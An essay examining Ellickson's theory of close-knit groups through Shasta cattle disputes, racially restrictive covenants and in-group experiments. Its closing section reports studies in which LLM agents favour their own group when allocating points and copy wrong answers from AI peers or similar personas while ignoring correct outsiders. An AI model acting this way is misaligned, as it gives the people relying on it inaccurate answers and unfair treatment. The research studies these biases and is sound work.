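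He reports that ranchette owners admire the ranchers and the old customs. At least eight of them built fences at their own expense to keep out one rancher's herds, and at least two of the eight thought he was within his rights, though most did not. But his interviews provide the weakest evidence on the point his critics stress most. He spoke to 28 landowners (11 ranchers, 4 farmers and 13 ranchette owners) and admits that they were probably older, wealthier, longer settled and more active in local affairs than average. His sample therefore probably underrepresents the newest and poorest ranchette owners, who had the least power to object.

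### Order from the top

The legal scholar Tehila Sagy goes further in *What's So Private about Private Ordering?* (2011), arguing that communities that settle their own disputes typically do so because they are hierarchies. The people at the top gain from keeping quarrels out of court because, inside the community, they decide the rules and who has broken them. The people at the bottom depend on the community too much to refuse. Officials help by turning them away when they ask for protection. Sagy says none of this requires a conspiracy. She allows that a community of equals could also keep order by itself, but she finds no such case in the literature.

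Besides Shasta, Sagy examines New York's diamond dealers and the Israeli kibbutzim, where her evidence is more direct. In a survey she cites, members of one category of kibbutz said how they would deal with a sexual offence by a high-status member against a low-status one. Sixty-four per cent wanted to handle it discreetly and 16 per cent wanted to go to the police. The survey measured attitudes rather than behaviour, but its question covered status. For Shasta, she has to rely on incidents that Ellickson collected for another purpose.

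When ranchette owners in open range complained about stray cattle, Brad Bogue, the county's animal control officer, told them about the rancher's rights. Sagy objects that he should have told them about their own rights to seize the animals, claim compensation or get a court order, and she concludes that officials were steering newcomers away from the law. But Ellickson reports that Bogue's first priority was to find the owner of the cattle and ask him to fetch them promptly. Bogue also explained to the owner why it was in his interest to take better care of them.

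Bogue was also mostly right about the law. In open range a landowner generally had the rights that Sagy lists only if a lawful fence enclosed his land or the rancher had sent the cattle there on purpose. Her criticism is fair if Bogue gave the same speech to people who had such a fence. He probably got newcomers without one more than the law entitled them to. The law itself was hard on them, because a 40-acre ranchette cost about $40,000 and fencing it cost about $4,000 more, in effect adding 10 per cent to the price of the land for a newcomer who wanted legal protection.

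Sagy also cites the law enforcement official who promised to look the other way if a rancher castrated a trespassing bull. She thinks he made room for private justice by staying out of it. He did in this one case, many years before the interviews. But to show that officials favoured ranchers, she would need evidence that a ranchette owner asked for the same indulgence and was refused. That may have happened, but the bull incident doesn't show it.

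### Two petitions

In the early 1970s, three herds of mountain cattle were straying into Round Mountain. Paul Totten's cattle found a path from his leased forest to farmer John Woodbury's 60-acre alfalfa field. When Woodbury telephoned, Totten would eventually drive them back, but not as promptly or permanently as Woodbury wanted. The second herd belonged to Bob Moquet, the head of an old pioneer clan, who blatantly ignored complaints. His behavior fits poorly with Ellickson's view that gossip works best on old families. The third herd belonged to a doctor in Redding, whose cowboy thought that people who objected to stray cattle should fence them out.

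Woodbury allied with Steve Mattingly, a modernist who raised pedigree cattle and feared that Moquet's bulls would mate with his cows. With a few longtime residents they drew up a petition to close 56 square miles of range, and 72 people signed it. In March 1973 Mattingly sent it to John Caton, the district's newly elected county supervisor, who lived on a ranchette himself. Caton asked them to wait while he tried to mediate. That summer cattle got into Woodbury's alfalfa more than a dozen times. In December the county's Board of Supervisors voted four to one to close the range. The doctor was the only significant speaker against the closure, and the minutes mention nobody from the Cattlemen's Association.

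The ranchers began calling the area "Caton's Folly". Ellickson writes that "Caton got the point", and for the next decade Caton persuaded the Board to reject every petition to close more of the northeastern foothills.

According to Sagy, the ranchers ignored the hearing because it didn't matter to them, and ridicule was the more effective weapon. It is plausible that ridicule, in this case a nickname, had that much influence. But the ranchers soon regretted not fighting the petition, which would be strange if they had thought the hearing unimportant. Most likely they had underestimated it. Caton also had an ordinary political reason to change his mind. The ranchers were organized, while the ranchette owners and motorists, though potentially more numerous, were not.

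The closure helped the people who had asked for it. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten notes that traditionalists give up their grazing leases in an area after the range closes, mainly because they fear having to pay when a motorist hits a cow. Ellickson says rural residents exaggerate this risk. Many of the men who had leased forest near Round Mountain did not renew. Woodbury had found cattle in his field almost weekly in 1973, but by the early 1980s he had a couple of trespasses a year. His telephone calls, the neighbourly remedy, had helped him much less.

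The 1973 petition is evidence against Sagy's picture of a ruling elite that always gets its way. It is weaker evidence that newcomers had power, because its leaders were a rancher, a farmer who had been there since 1966 and some longtime residents.

Doug Heinz, a newcomer, led the next campaign to close the range. He was a craftsman from southern California who had bought 20 acres near the hamlet of Oak Run in 1978. By 1981, Frank Ellis, the rancher whose cattle ate Larry Brennan's hay, was running two to three thousand head around Oak Run. His cowboys drove them across other people's unfenced land and grazed them there for free. Ellis's cattle broke through Heinz's fence several times, and one snowy day Ellis's men dropped hay for 200 cattle in Heinz's driveway. Heinz seized three animals, kept them for three months without telling Ellis, and sued him for the cost of boarding them. He then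 circulated a petition to close 96 square miles, which 42 people signed.

Caton publicized it at once and showed it to Wayne Thompson, a small sheep rancher, who collected 146 signatures for keeping the range open. The Board's staff notified the Cattlemen's Association, as they had routinely since Round Mountain, and the Association gathered 24 more. At the hearing in February 1982, 13 people spoke against the closure and 6 for it. One of Heinz's allies said that when he "saw all those cowboy hats" he knew they would lose. The Board rejected the petition unanimously.

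A supervisor alerted one side's supporters, and the county had a standing procedure for warning the ranchers' organization. These facts support Sagy's claim about official help better than the bull or Bogue's phone manner does. Notifying people whom an ordinance will affect is also ordinary fairness, but the ranchette owners had no organization for the county to notify.

The 146 signatures are harder to fit into Sagy's account. Most of the signers lived around Oak Run, and Brennan, who drafted their petition, had a ranchette and had lost his hay to Ellis's herd. Sagy might answer that Brennan had taken on the outlook of the people above him. The simpler explanation is that he liked the open range and blamed Ellis for abusing it. Most of the complaints in Heinz's own petition were about "one rancher".

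Ellis is also hard to place in any hierarchy. He had the biggest ranching operation in the foothills, but he had arrived only in about 1973. When a supervisor asked whether the cattlemen could put pressure on him, the president of their association said that it wouldn't work because Ellis hadn't been in the county "all that long". The old families had no more control over him than Heinz did. Caton got him to build three miles of fence, at a cost of perhaps $10,000, by threatening to support a closure. The fence kept cattle off the road, but it didn't help Heinz, whose land lay between the fence and the ranch. Yngvesson has a good argument here, because an official got the fence built by threatening to change the law, which makes it a poor example of order without law.

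Beef prices fell and Ellis's banks seized his cattle. He left in May 1982, after ordering his men to destroy the fence. Heinz had already moved to Redding. Their lawsuit ended with Ellis paying Heinz $300 in damages and $100 toward his legal fees.

### The rule and the means of enforcing it

The custom that an owner is responsible for his animals was good for newcomers, and in open range it protected them more than the law did. If ranchers had wanted a custom that served them at newcomers' expense, they could have adopted the legal rule, which they fought hard to keep. Instead they acknowledged a stricter duty. This is the strongest evidence for Ellickson's view, and neither critic has a good explanation for it.

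Applying the same rule to newcomers doesn't prove that their interests counted. Ranchers needed a rule like this for dealing with each other, and applying it to everyone was simpler than keeping a second one for ranchette owners, so the newcomers could have benefited by accident.

Newcomers were at a disadvantage when somebody broke the rule. Shasta has customs about which remedy to try first, which Ellickson calls controller-selecting norms, and these favour people who own cattle and know how to handle them. A rancher can round up a stray bull and leave it somewhere inconvenient for its owner. A retired couple from Los Angeles would rather call the county, which locals consider a more serious step. Ranchette owners told Ellickson that requests to remove cattle worked better when they came from someone with authority. Newcomers could also gossip and keep a mental tally of favours, but ranchers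 had little reason to care what they thought, and most newcomers had few favours to offer a rancher.

Newcomers did have recourse outside these customs. The Astral Codex Ten review mentions that they sometimes claimed on a rancher's insurance, which didn't depend on how long they had lived in the county. They could also petition the Board. Yngvesson quotes Ellickson as saying that traditionalists feared the Board "more than they fear law enforcement authorities". But an insurance claim is a demand for money, which neighbours frown on, and a petition asks the government to change the law. Newcomers therefore had some power, but much of it came from outside the informal system.

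Ellickson's figures allow a rough check on what poor enforcement cost. Totten leased about 30 square miles of forest, which would feed 64 cow-calf pairs at 300 acres per pair. Unfenced grazing rented for about $3 a month per pair in 1982, so five months of grazing for all 64 pairs was worth a little under $1,000. If the tract were square, fencing it would take 22 miles of fence and cost about $88,000. Fencing the cattle in was therefore far too expensive, and Totten's practical choice was to let them drift or give up the lease.

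The rent is a minimum estimate of the grazing's value, since the grazing may have been worth more to Totten than he paid. Still, a dozen raids on an alfalfa field could plausibly do most of $1,000 in damage, and a road accident could cost far more. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten mentions a couple who lost $100,000 after a motorist hit three of their cattle. The grazing probably lowered the group's total welfare if the losses of Woodbury, the gardeners and the drivers count, but probably raised it if only the traditionalists' gains and losses count.

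A defender could add that the traditionalists valued the ranching life as well as the grass, and one local appraiser did attribute the low returns on ranches partly to the psychic income owners got from ranching. But if Ellickson's measure ignores a landowner's special attachment to a patch of grass, it should also ignore a rancher's special attachment to turning cattle loose on a mountain. The measure does count social status, and the traditionalists had some at stake, though it is hard to see how anyone could quantify it.

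Even so, Totten and Moquet were breaking the custom, and their neighbours couldn't make them stop until the county intervened.

### The membership dilemma

If the ranchette owners were members of the group, Ellickson's hypothesis does not apply to the place that inspired it. The hypothesis covers only groups in which informal power is widely spread, and the ranchette owners had few informal ways to punish a rancher who wronged them.

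If the newcomers were not members, the ranchers by themselves may well have been close-knit, and the hypothesis then predicts customs that serve ranchers. It gives no reason to expect the same customs to benefit the ranchette owners, so any benefit to them would be a matter of luck.

Ellickson could reply that a group can be more or less close-knit, and Yngvesson notes that he allows for variation in how intimate and continuous members' relations are. On this view, customs benefit people roughly in proportion to the power they have over their neighbours. This is plausible and fits both the ranchers' courtesy to each other and Heinz's troubles. It also brings him quite close to Sagy, who also thinks that customs depend on power. They would still disagree about how unequal Shasta was, and about whether the ranchers' customs benefited most people or were a way of keeping control.

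Ellickson could also count petitions and insurance claims as power, which would make the ranchette owners full members of the group. But his definition refers to informal power. If the owners had power only because they could go to the Board of Supervisors, he would have to give up much of his claim that neighbours in Shasta keep order without the law.

A direct test would compare how quickly ranchers fetched their strays from ranchettes and from other ranches, after allowing for distance and the number of animals. Ellickson could not have run this test with 28 interviews and a nonrandom sample.

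The number of ranchette owners grew every year. In the census division that includes the northeastern foothills, the population rose from 3,049 in 1970 to 6,784 in 1980, and the growing number of voters with gardens and no cattle should have been able to close more range. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten reports that there were no closures after 1973. That may show how well the ranchers defended themselves, but the reviewer suspects that perhaps hardly anyone else cared.

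## Racially restricted neighbourhoods: when exclusion is the purpose of the norm

Shasta's ranchers sold land to newcomers and then quarrelled with them about cattle, whereas white homeowners in many American cities wanted to keep Black newcomers out altogether. For much of the twentieth century, these homeowners pressed one another not to sell or let houses to Black families and tried to drive out families who moved in anyway, though they did not object to Black servants.

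One tool of exclusion was the racial covenant, a promise attached to a piece of land that no Black person would buy or rent it. Some covenants also barred Jews or Asians. Unlike an ordinary contract, which generally binds only the people who make it, a covenant also binds later owners. Roithmayr, in *There Goes the Neighborhood*, quotes a typical agreement in which neighbours paid each other a token five dollars for the promise.

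*Saving the Neighborhood* (Brooks and Rose 2013) traces the history of racially restrictive covenants. Developers of expensive subdivisions began using them regularly in the early 1900s, alongside rules on building styles. Courts at first disliked private restrictions that tied up land for decades, but they became more accepting in the 1920s, and covenants spread to older neighbourhoods. Estate agents and banks encouraged them, as did the Federal Housing Administration, which insured home loans.

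### Neighbours who needed covenants and neighbours who didn't

The most cohesive white working-class neighbourhoods seldom used covenants. Their residents relied on polite warnings, then threats, then violence, and in many places that was enough to keep Black people out. The same was true of "sundown towns", all-white small towns where no Black person was supposed to be after dark. White residents of these places had often lived side by side for generations, done the same work, attended the same churches and gossiped about each other. They look close-knit by Ellickson's definition, and they kept their rule without courts, as his theory says such groups can.

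Middle-class neighbourhoods made more use of covenants. Their residents moved more often, worked in different trades and had few relatives nearby, so they could not be sure what the people next door thought or would do. A new subdivision had no community until the houses sold. Brooks and Rose argue that white buyers learned from a covenant what the others expected, and Black buyers learned that they weren't welcome. They compare it to a no-smoking rule in a public building. Friends who want someone to put out a cigarette rarely call the building supervisor, but they can mention the rule to make their request look like more than a personal whim.

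In older neighbourhoods, residents often signed covenants only when some of them seemed about to sell to Black buyers, and outside organizations did much to establish and enforce the agreements. The St. Louis Real Estate Exchange became a party to covenants so that it could enforce them. It cared most about streets next to growing Black districts, because these shielded white neighbourhoods further away. For a time, the University of Chicago took part in covenants covering the area around its campus.

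Only a handful of states developed a significant body of court cases about racial covenants, and Brooks and Rose take this as evidence that the covenants worked mainly as signals. This is weak evidence by itself, since a legal threat that everyone believes also produces few lawsuits. But the case of Carl Hansberry, a Black businessman who moved into a covenanted part of Chicago, shows that neighbours with a covenant did not leave everything to the courts. Some of the white residents sued him, and others vandalized his property and harassed his children. Harassment took less money and time than a lawsuit, at least for some of the people willing to do it.

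### After *Shelley v. Kraemer*

The United States Constitution requires governments, but not private individuals, to give people equal protection of the laws, and racial covenants had survived because of that distinction. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court held that a court violates this requirement when it enforces a racial covenant. Homeowners could still write and obey such covenants, but they could no longer get a judge to remove a Black family that had bought a house in spite of one.

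The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, which had fought covenants in court for years, hoped that integration would follow *Shelley*, but many white residents moved away as Black families arrived, and neighbourhoods became segregated again. More surprisingly, developers went on writing covenants, and the Federal Housing Administration went on insuring houses in newly covenanted subdivisions for more than a year after the ruling. Some developers expected the Court to reverse itself. A second ruling in 1953 ended that hope, but people still put racial covenants into title documents until the Fair Housing Act outlawed them in 1968.

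Brooks and Rose conclude that being able to sue had never mattered as much as civil rights lawyers thought. White buyers could still see from a covenant that their neighbours wanted segregation, and Black buyers could still see it as a warning. Brooks (2011) makes the same argument in an earlier article, describing covenants as signals that coordinated homeowners and institutions without help from judges.

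The view that covenants worked as signals is convincing for those that developers wrote from scratch after 1953, since it is hard to see what else they were for. It is less convincing for old covenants, because clerks copied them from one deed to the next. In 1986 a background check on William Rehnquist, then a nominee for chief justice, found that the deed to his summer house in Vermont barred anyone of the "Hebrew race". He said that he had not known about the restriction or had forgotten it, and a Jewish neighbour was startled to hear that it existed. If nobody had read a covenant, it cannot have kept anyone out by acting as a signal. The departure of white residents also makes it hard to say how much of the segregation after 1948 was due to covenants.

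### Esteem as a reward for excluding people

Brooks and Rose explain how white neighbours coordinated. The law professor Richard McAdams (1995) tries to explain in *Cooperation and Conflict* why they wanted to exclude anybody and why individuals gave up money to do it.

Gary Becker's leading economic account of discrimination treated it as a taste for avoiding contact with people of another race. McAdams thinks this fits the segregated South badly. White people who refused to share a railway carriage with Black passengers still employed Black cooks and nursemaids. They outlawed interracial marriage, although anyone who disliked the idea could choose not to marry across racial lines. They also punished other white people for being courteous to Black people, which a wish to avoid contact doesn't explain.

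McAdams assumes that people want others to think well of them, as an end in itself. They care most about the opinion of people who know them, so a group of friends or neighbours can get its members to make sacrifices by admiring those who help the group and looking down on those who don't. Admiring someone or thinking less of them takes hardly any effort, so if disapproval hurts by itself, nobody needs a reward for enforcing a norm. This is simpler than Ellickson's answer, in which elders or God reward the enforcers.

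McAdams supports this with experiments in which strangers chose whether to give something up for others. When the gains went to their own group, ten minutes of discussion raised cooperation from 34 to 69 per cent. When the gains went to another group, discussion made almost no difference (33 per cent without it and 31 per cent with it). The researchers attributed the effect to a sense of group identity, while McAdams attributes it to esteem. Either way, the results show that people can become more generous to their group without becoming more generous in general.

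The rest of the theory concerns strangers, who have little to judge each other by except visible traits. Each person therefore gains or loses esteem according to how people regard others who look like them. This gives members of a group a selfish reason to raise its standing, and they reward those who do so with esteem within the group. This can be harmless. If the students of one university care only about football and those of its rival only about academic results, both can feel superior. But general social standing is relative, so a group can rise by pushing another down. McAdams thinks white Americans did this to Black Americans.

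On McAdams's account, refusing a good offer from a Black buyer gains the seller status because it costs the seller money. McAdams borrows from Aristotle the idea that an insult is stronger when the person giving it gains nothing else by it. Refusing to trade also keeps Black people poorer, which further lowers their standing in a society that admires wealth. The theory predicts more discrimination in small towns, where everyone knows who broke the norm, and among poorer white people, who have fewer other ways to gain status.

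Shasta provides a small example. Ellickson concluded that cattlemen fought proposals to close the range mainly because they took a closure as "a conspicuous kick in the teeth", and McAdams reads this as a contest over status in which both sides spent money and effort. A later paper, Brundage and Tavani (2022), formally models a similar idea about discrimination. In the model, a dominant group spends resources to keep its relative position, though some of its members leave the effort to others. The marginalized group has limited means of resisting, and society as a whole loses. The model shows that this account is consistent but does not provide evidence that it is true.

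### Does the hypothesis predict exclusion?

Ellickson's measure of welfare includes status, so if white neighbours gain status by keeping Black families out, his total includes that gain but not the families' loss.

Suppose ten white households live on a street and one wants to sell. A white buyer will pay $8,000. A Black family offers $10,000 and would pay up to $12,000. Selling to the family would give the owner an extra $2,000 but cost each of the other nine households $400 in lost status and house value, or $3,600 in all. The ten households together would lose $1,600, so the hypothesis predicts a norm against the sale. But the family would gain $2,000, the difference between what the house is worth to it and what it pays. If the family's gain is included, the sale produces a net gain of $400, even before counting the humiliation of being turned away.

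If each neighbour lost only $200, the street would gain $200 overall from the sale, and the hypothesis would predict a norm that allowed it. So the hypothesis predicts exclusion wherever members value it more than it costs them, and it relies on something like McAdams's theory to explain why they would value it so much. Given what many white homeowners of the period wanted, Ellickson's theory predicts that a close-knit street would exclude Black families.

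A defender could answer that white buyers partly caused the fall in house prices themselves by avoiding mixed streets. If they had stopped doing so, owners could have sold to anyone and kept the higher offers. White people as a whole may therefore have been better off without the norm, unless they placed a very high value on the status it gave them. I think this is right, but prices on a single street would still have fallen if it had dropped the norm, because its ten households could not change what buyers across the city believed. The white population of a whole city is also far too large and scattered to be close-knit, so Ellickson's hypothesis does not apply to it.

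Ellickson's measure ignores private feelings, but it can still count this kind of status. He has neighbours value things at what an ordinary person would pay, so if most buyers would pay more to live on an all-white street, the premium goes into the total. A white resident who would have welcomed Black neighbours is then counted as losing as much as everyone else from a sale to a Black buyer. Brooks and Rose point out that talk of property values also let people present their own prejudice as a fact about the market, although they add that the fear of falling prices was often justified.

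McAdams thinks that norms like this one leave society worse off, and he compares them to theft. In his view, Black people lose at least as much status as white people gain, so the transfer produces no net gain. White people also give up beneficial trades to bring it about, and Black people spend money and effort defending themselves. Laws against discrimination may therefore be efficient for the same reason laws against theft are.

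### Sellers who broke ranks

The norm also cost white sellers money, so economists have doubted that it could last. Brooks describes the conventional account, in which the first Black buyers offered substantial premiums to enter white neighbourhoods. "Blockbusters", dealers who looked for weak spots in white areas, bought cheaply from white owners and resold at high prices to Black families. Once a neighbourhood had begun to change, enforcing a covenant could hurt the white owners who were leaving, because hardly anyone except Black families wanted to buy.

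Brooks and Rose use two games from game theory to describe the owners' position, though they warn that no real situation fits a game exactly. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. An owner with a high offer may be in this position, since she gains by selling whether or not her neighbours sell. In a Stag Hunt, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, and stops only for fear that they won't. An owner who wants to stay, but not to be the last to leave, is in a Stag Hunt. This difference helps explain what covenants could do after 1948, when courts could no longer enforce them. An unenforceable promise might reassure the owner who wants to stay, but it would take some penalty to stop the owner with the high offer from selling.

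Sellers were also hard to penalize. Ellickson's neighbours behave well because they expect to need each other later, but someone who is moving away needs the others much less. Covenants bound owners in advance, which partly solved this problem for as long as courts would enforce them. Harassing the buyers was another partial solution, because they had to live on the street afterwards.

Becker expected competition to erode discrimination, because people who trade with everybody should do better than people who don't. The economist George Akerlof showed how it could survive. If some people refuse to deal with anyone who breaks the norm, the norm-breaker has to spend more time finding customers or workers and bargains from a weaker position, so breaking the norm may not be profitable. McAdams adds that people join the boycott because it earns them esteem. Two other scholars of law and economics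 doubted that social pressure was enough. Robert Cooter compared white Southerners to a cartel whose members are always tempted to cheat, and thought they probably needed segregation laws to prevent it. Richard Epstein thought they needed violence. McAdams agrees that segregation as severe as the South's required both, but argues that social pressure alone can sustain a milder version.

McAdams cites a 1992 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston as evidence that discrimination continued after the old laws ended. The paper compared mortgage applications from Black and white applicants in similar circumstances, and found that lenders in the Boston area turned down the Black applicants 60 per cent more often. Because it studied lenders and not neighbours, it does not measure the effects of covenants, and McAdams acknowledges that critics dispute the methods of research like this.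 Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that competition had already ended discrimination.

The fact that some white residents broke the norm shows that it was expensive to follow and that loosely connected neighbourhoods struggled to maintain it, but not that it lowered the residents' total welfare. In the invented street, the seller who refuses the Black family gives up $2,000, and the norm is still best for the ten households together.

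A better defence of Ellickson is that covenants were hardly order without law, because they depended on courts until 1948 and were promoted by a government agency and the property industry. This fairly describes the middle-class neighbourhoods, but the cohesive working-class areas and the sundown towns excluded outsiders without covenants, and they are closer to his idea of a close-knit group.

### Did exclusion break the basic rules?

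Ellickson can also say that these cases fall outside his theory, which takes basic rights as settled. People who vandalize a man's house or threaten his children violate those rights, so a theory about everyday cooperation need not explain their conduct, let alone count it as a success.

The violence against Hansberry is harder to justify than the illegal force in Ellickson's account of Shasta. People in Shasta who used illegal force, for instance by shooting stray cattle, were defending somebody's land against an intrusion, whereas Hansberry's neighbours used force against a man living in his own house.

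The appeal to basic rules works less well against racial covenants. Property law has generally allowed owners to restrict how land is used, since a noisy or smelly use harms the neighbours, but has disfavoured restrictions on who may own it. A defender of Ellickson's hypothesis could therefore say that the covenants broke a basic rule of free exchange and that courts were wrong to make an exception for them. But owners signed the covenants voluntarily, and judges enforced them for decades. The covenants were part of the basic rules until 1948 if those rules are whatever the law of the time protected. If they are instead what the law should have protected, Ellickson needs a theory of rights to identify them, and his hypothesis doesn't include one.

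The reply does not address quiet refusals. An owner who refused to sell to a Black buyer because she would have been ashamed to face her neighbours used no force and took nobody's property. Enough refusals of this kind could close a neighbourhood to Black families, and McAdams argues that the harm spreads because people do business with those they know socially. A family shut out of a street or a club also misses many of the dealings in which its neighbours come to trust each other.

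A critic can also object that setting aside breaches of basic rights removes the worst cases by definition. If the theory doesn't apply to a close-knit group once it turns violent, violence can never count against the claim that close-knit groups have good norms. Ellickson may limit his subject this way, and he never claimed that norms treat outsiders well. But anyone who uses the hypothesis to argue for leaving a community to govern itself has to deal with the cases he left out, because neighbours can use the same gossip and loyalty to get stray cattle returned and to keep non-white families off their street.

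Black families had little informal power over white homeowners who refused to deal with them, so they looked for help elsewhere. Some moved in anyway and accepted the consequences. The *Chicago Defender*, the leading Black newspaper, applauded people who broke covenants, and lawyers challenged covenants in court. McAdams notes that the civil rights movement overcame the same temptation to let others do the work through churches and other small groups whose members cared about one another's opinions.

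## Experiments on whom people and AI agents favour

White homeowners who turned away Black buyers also had to consider house prices and their neighbours' threats, so their history can't show how far people favour their own group when nothing else pushes them to. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by holding the stakes fixed and changing only who belongs to which group. They first did this with people and now also do it with AI agents, which are programs, built on language models, that take actions to complete a task.

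### Bystanders in Papua New Guinea

In 2006 the economists Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr published in *Nature* the results of a game they had run in Papua New Guinea with members of two clans, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika, which were not enemies. A divider received 10 kina, a good day's wage, and decided how much to give a recipient, who had no say. A bystander received 5 kina and could spend 1 or 2 of them to punish the divider. Each kina the bystander spent took 3 from the divider, and none of this money went to the recipient.

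Players knew which clan the others came from but not who they were. Before learning what the divider had done, the bystander chose a response to each of the 11 possible gifts, from nothing to all 10 kina. Bernhard explained the game in Pidgin with coins and cups, and she excluded anyone who could not answer test questions about the rules. Each group of players met only once, so a bystander who paid to punish could expect nothing in return.

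In some games all three players came from one clan. In the others, the divider, the recipient or the bystander came from a different clan than the other two. *Beware of the Others?* (2006), a blog post about the study, reports that in every combination, the less the divider gave, the more bystanders paid to punish. They paid the most when an outsider gave little to a member of their clan, and a little less when all three players were from the same clan. They paid much less when the recipient was an outsider, whether the divider belonged to the bystander's clan or the recipient's.

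Dividers expected this, and they gave more to recipients from their own clan and less when the bystander was a clansman who might be lenient. The victim's clan mattered more to bystanders than the offender's, so someone who was cheated could count on his own clan and hardly anyone else. *Beware of the Others?* suggests that punishing outsiders more severely warns them that whoever hurts one member will have trouble with the whole group. Still, dividers gave something to outsiders, and some bystanders paid to punish on an outsider's behalf.

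Ellickson's hypothesis is about a group's total welfare, and we can work out from the rules of the game what would maximize a clan's money. Suppose the divider keeps everything and the bystander spends 2 kina on punishing him. The divider is left with 4 kina, the bystander with 3 and the recipient with none, so together they have 7 of the 15 kina they started with. If all three belong to the same clan, it has lost 8 kina. Sharing could not have increased the clan's money either, because a gift from one member to another leaves the total unchanged.

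If the divider is an outsider, the same punishment costs the bystander's clan only 2 kina, and the threat of it can bring money into the clan. A divider who expects to lose 6 kina for keeping everything would end up with 4, while an equal split would leave him with 5. A clan that cared only about its total money would therefore punish stingy outsiders but not stingy members. The bystanders did punish outsiders most heavily when the victim was a clansman, but they also punished their own members heavily.

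In this game, a rule of equal sharing only moves money from one person to another, and Ellickson leaves such rules out of his theory. A defender of the hypothesis could say that sharing raises welfare in village life because it insures people against bad luck, and that the players brought the habit to the game. That is plausible, but the game can't test it. The hypothesis is better at explaining whom bystanders protected than why they cared about fair shares at all.

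Results from two clans may not hold elsewhere. Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2010), in *The ‘spiteful’ origins of human cooperation*, compared societies of different sizes and found that people in smaller ones gave less when they could divide money as they liked, so small communities are not necessarily generous. People in smaller societies were just as willing to reject a stingy offer when rejecting it left both sides with nothing.

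The comparison concerns generosity and retaliation, not favouritism. In similar games described by Henrich (2006), players learned from the script that their partners came from their own village or another local grouping, so there were no outsiders to favour or neglect.

Clans also differ from one another in more than name. Clansmen may favour each other because they share a name or because of what they have done for each other in the past. Goette, Huffman and Meier (2012) point out that nearly all economics experiments on groups avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to "minimal" groups, such as a red team and a blue team, that have nothing to do with their lives outside the laboratory. This isolates the effect of the name. The difference matters a good deal for AI agents, which can have a team label without any shared past.

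### Free points for the home team

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran 64 agents on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents played boarding-school pupils, split at random into two equal groups. In each trial an agent divided points between two other pupils by picking one of 13 columns in a table. Column 7 treated them about equally, and lower-numbered columns favoured the pupil in the top row. When the two pupils came from different groups, the one from the agent's own group was always in the top row. The agent received no points in the trial.

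The researchers used three tables that differed in how much the outsider lost when the insider gained. In the harshest table, the outsider lost roughly 4 points for every 2 that the insider gained. In the middle one, gains and losses were equal, and in the mildest the outsider lost about 2 for every 4 gained. Agents choosing between an insider and an outsider picked column 4.67 on average in the harshest table, 4.17 in the middle one and 2.84 in the mildest. When both recipients came from the same group, the averages stayed between about 6.5 and 6.9. The bias grew over the trials. It also persisted when the researchers swapped the rows of the middle table.

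The choices in the harshest table resemble the norm in the first section's invented example, which gave ten members less than it took from four outsiders. Column 5 gives the insider 4 points and takes 5 from the outsider, while column 4 gives 6 and takes 9. The average choice was between these two columns, so agents were usually willing to help their own side even when the other side lost more, although a mixture of neutral and extreme choices could produce the same average.

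Wang and colleagues then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, and the favouritism disappeared. The averages were 6.73, 6.72 and 6.95, statistically indistinguishable from those for choices between two members of the same group. The researchers think that models have learned from human writing to favour their own side, but have also learned a separate norm of consideration for humans, which limits this favouritism when an agent believes it is dealing with a person.

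The disappearance is clear in the data, but the explanation is mostly a guess. The experiment used one small model, and the prompt confusingly cast it as a schoolchild while calling the other side human. The instructions also said that an agent's final total would depend on what others gave it. The model may therefore have treated favouring its own side as a bargain among teammates, which is closer to Ellickson's reciprocity than to blind loyalty.

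### Whose mistakes a model copies

People can also favour others by believing them. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch put volunteers in a room with actors who all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and the volunteers went along about a third of the time. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted this experiment for 12 open-weight language models, which anyone can download. The models answered multiple-choice questions from nine tasks, including line comparisons, science questions and logic puzzles. Each question came with answers from seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. The researchers counted how often a model abandoned its own answer for the group's.

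Models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time when nobody had a group label. This rose to 17.4 per cent when the prompt described the model and its seven peers as AI assistants. When the prompt described the seven peers as human, the rate was 11.8 per cent, which was not a statistically significant drop from the unlabelled condition. The models therefore gave AI peers extra weight without clearly discounting humans.

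Models followed outsiders' wrong answers less often when the group labels were meaningless than when they named model families. Models in "Group Blue" followed a wrong answer from their own group 16.4 per cent of the time and one from "Group Green" 4.2 per cent of the time. When the labels named model families, they followed their own family 16.4 per cent of the time and GPT models 6.9 per cent.

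Labelling peers as fellow AIs raised the copying of wrong answers slightly more than the other two insider labels did. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, copied 40.8 per cent of the wrong answers when nobody had a label, and fewer under every label. Excluding that model, the rise was 4.6 percentage points for AI peers and 4.4 for a model's own family, a difference too small to show that being a fellow AI matters more than belonging to the same model family. The gap between insiders and outsiders was also smallest when the labels separated AI from human, at 5.6 points, compared with 9.5 for model families and 12.2 for colours.

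Soffer and colleagues suggest that the discount does not apply to humans because training rewards models for deferring to human input. They also suggest that models may assume unlabelled participants are human, in which case labelling them as human changes little. The human result would then depend on the choice of baseline, and the clearer finding would be that an AI majority sways models more often than a human majority does.

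The researchers also added an ally, one participant who gave the correct answer. In Asch's experiments, an ally cut the volunteers' conformity from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent. The models' conformity rose to 21.4 per cent when the wrong majority came from their own group and the ally was an outsider, and fell to 5.2 per cent when the majority were outsiders and the ally was an insider.

An outsider who gave the right answer thus made models more likely to stick with their own group's wrong one. This hurts insiders too, and a group that maximized its members' welfare would take good advice from anyone. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of these effects. Conformity without labels fell to 6.7 per cent, and average conformity to insider majorities (8.1 per cent) and outsider majorities (5.6 per cent) no longer differed significantly from that baseline.

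In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) defined the in-group by similarity. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B invented characters to play, each with an age, occupation and interests. Two peers, one with a similar character and one without, then argued for different wrong answers. The models adopted the similar peer's wrong answer more often, and the difference grew as the two peers became less alike. It mostly disappeared when the researchers hid the characters' descriptions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 mostly ignored the dissimilar peer even when that peer was right. Of three remedies the researchers tried on GPT-4o, an instruction to judge arguments only on their logic worked best.

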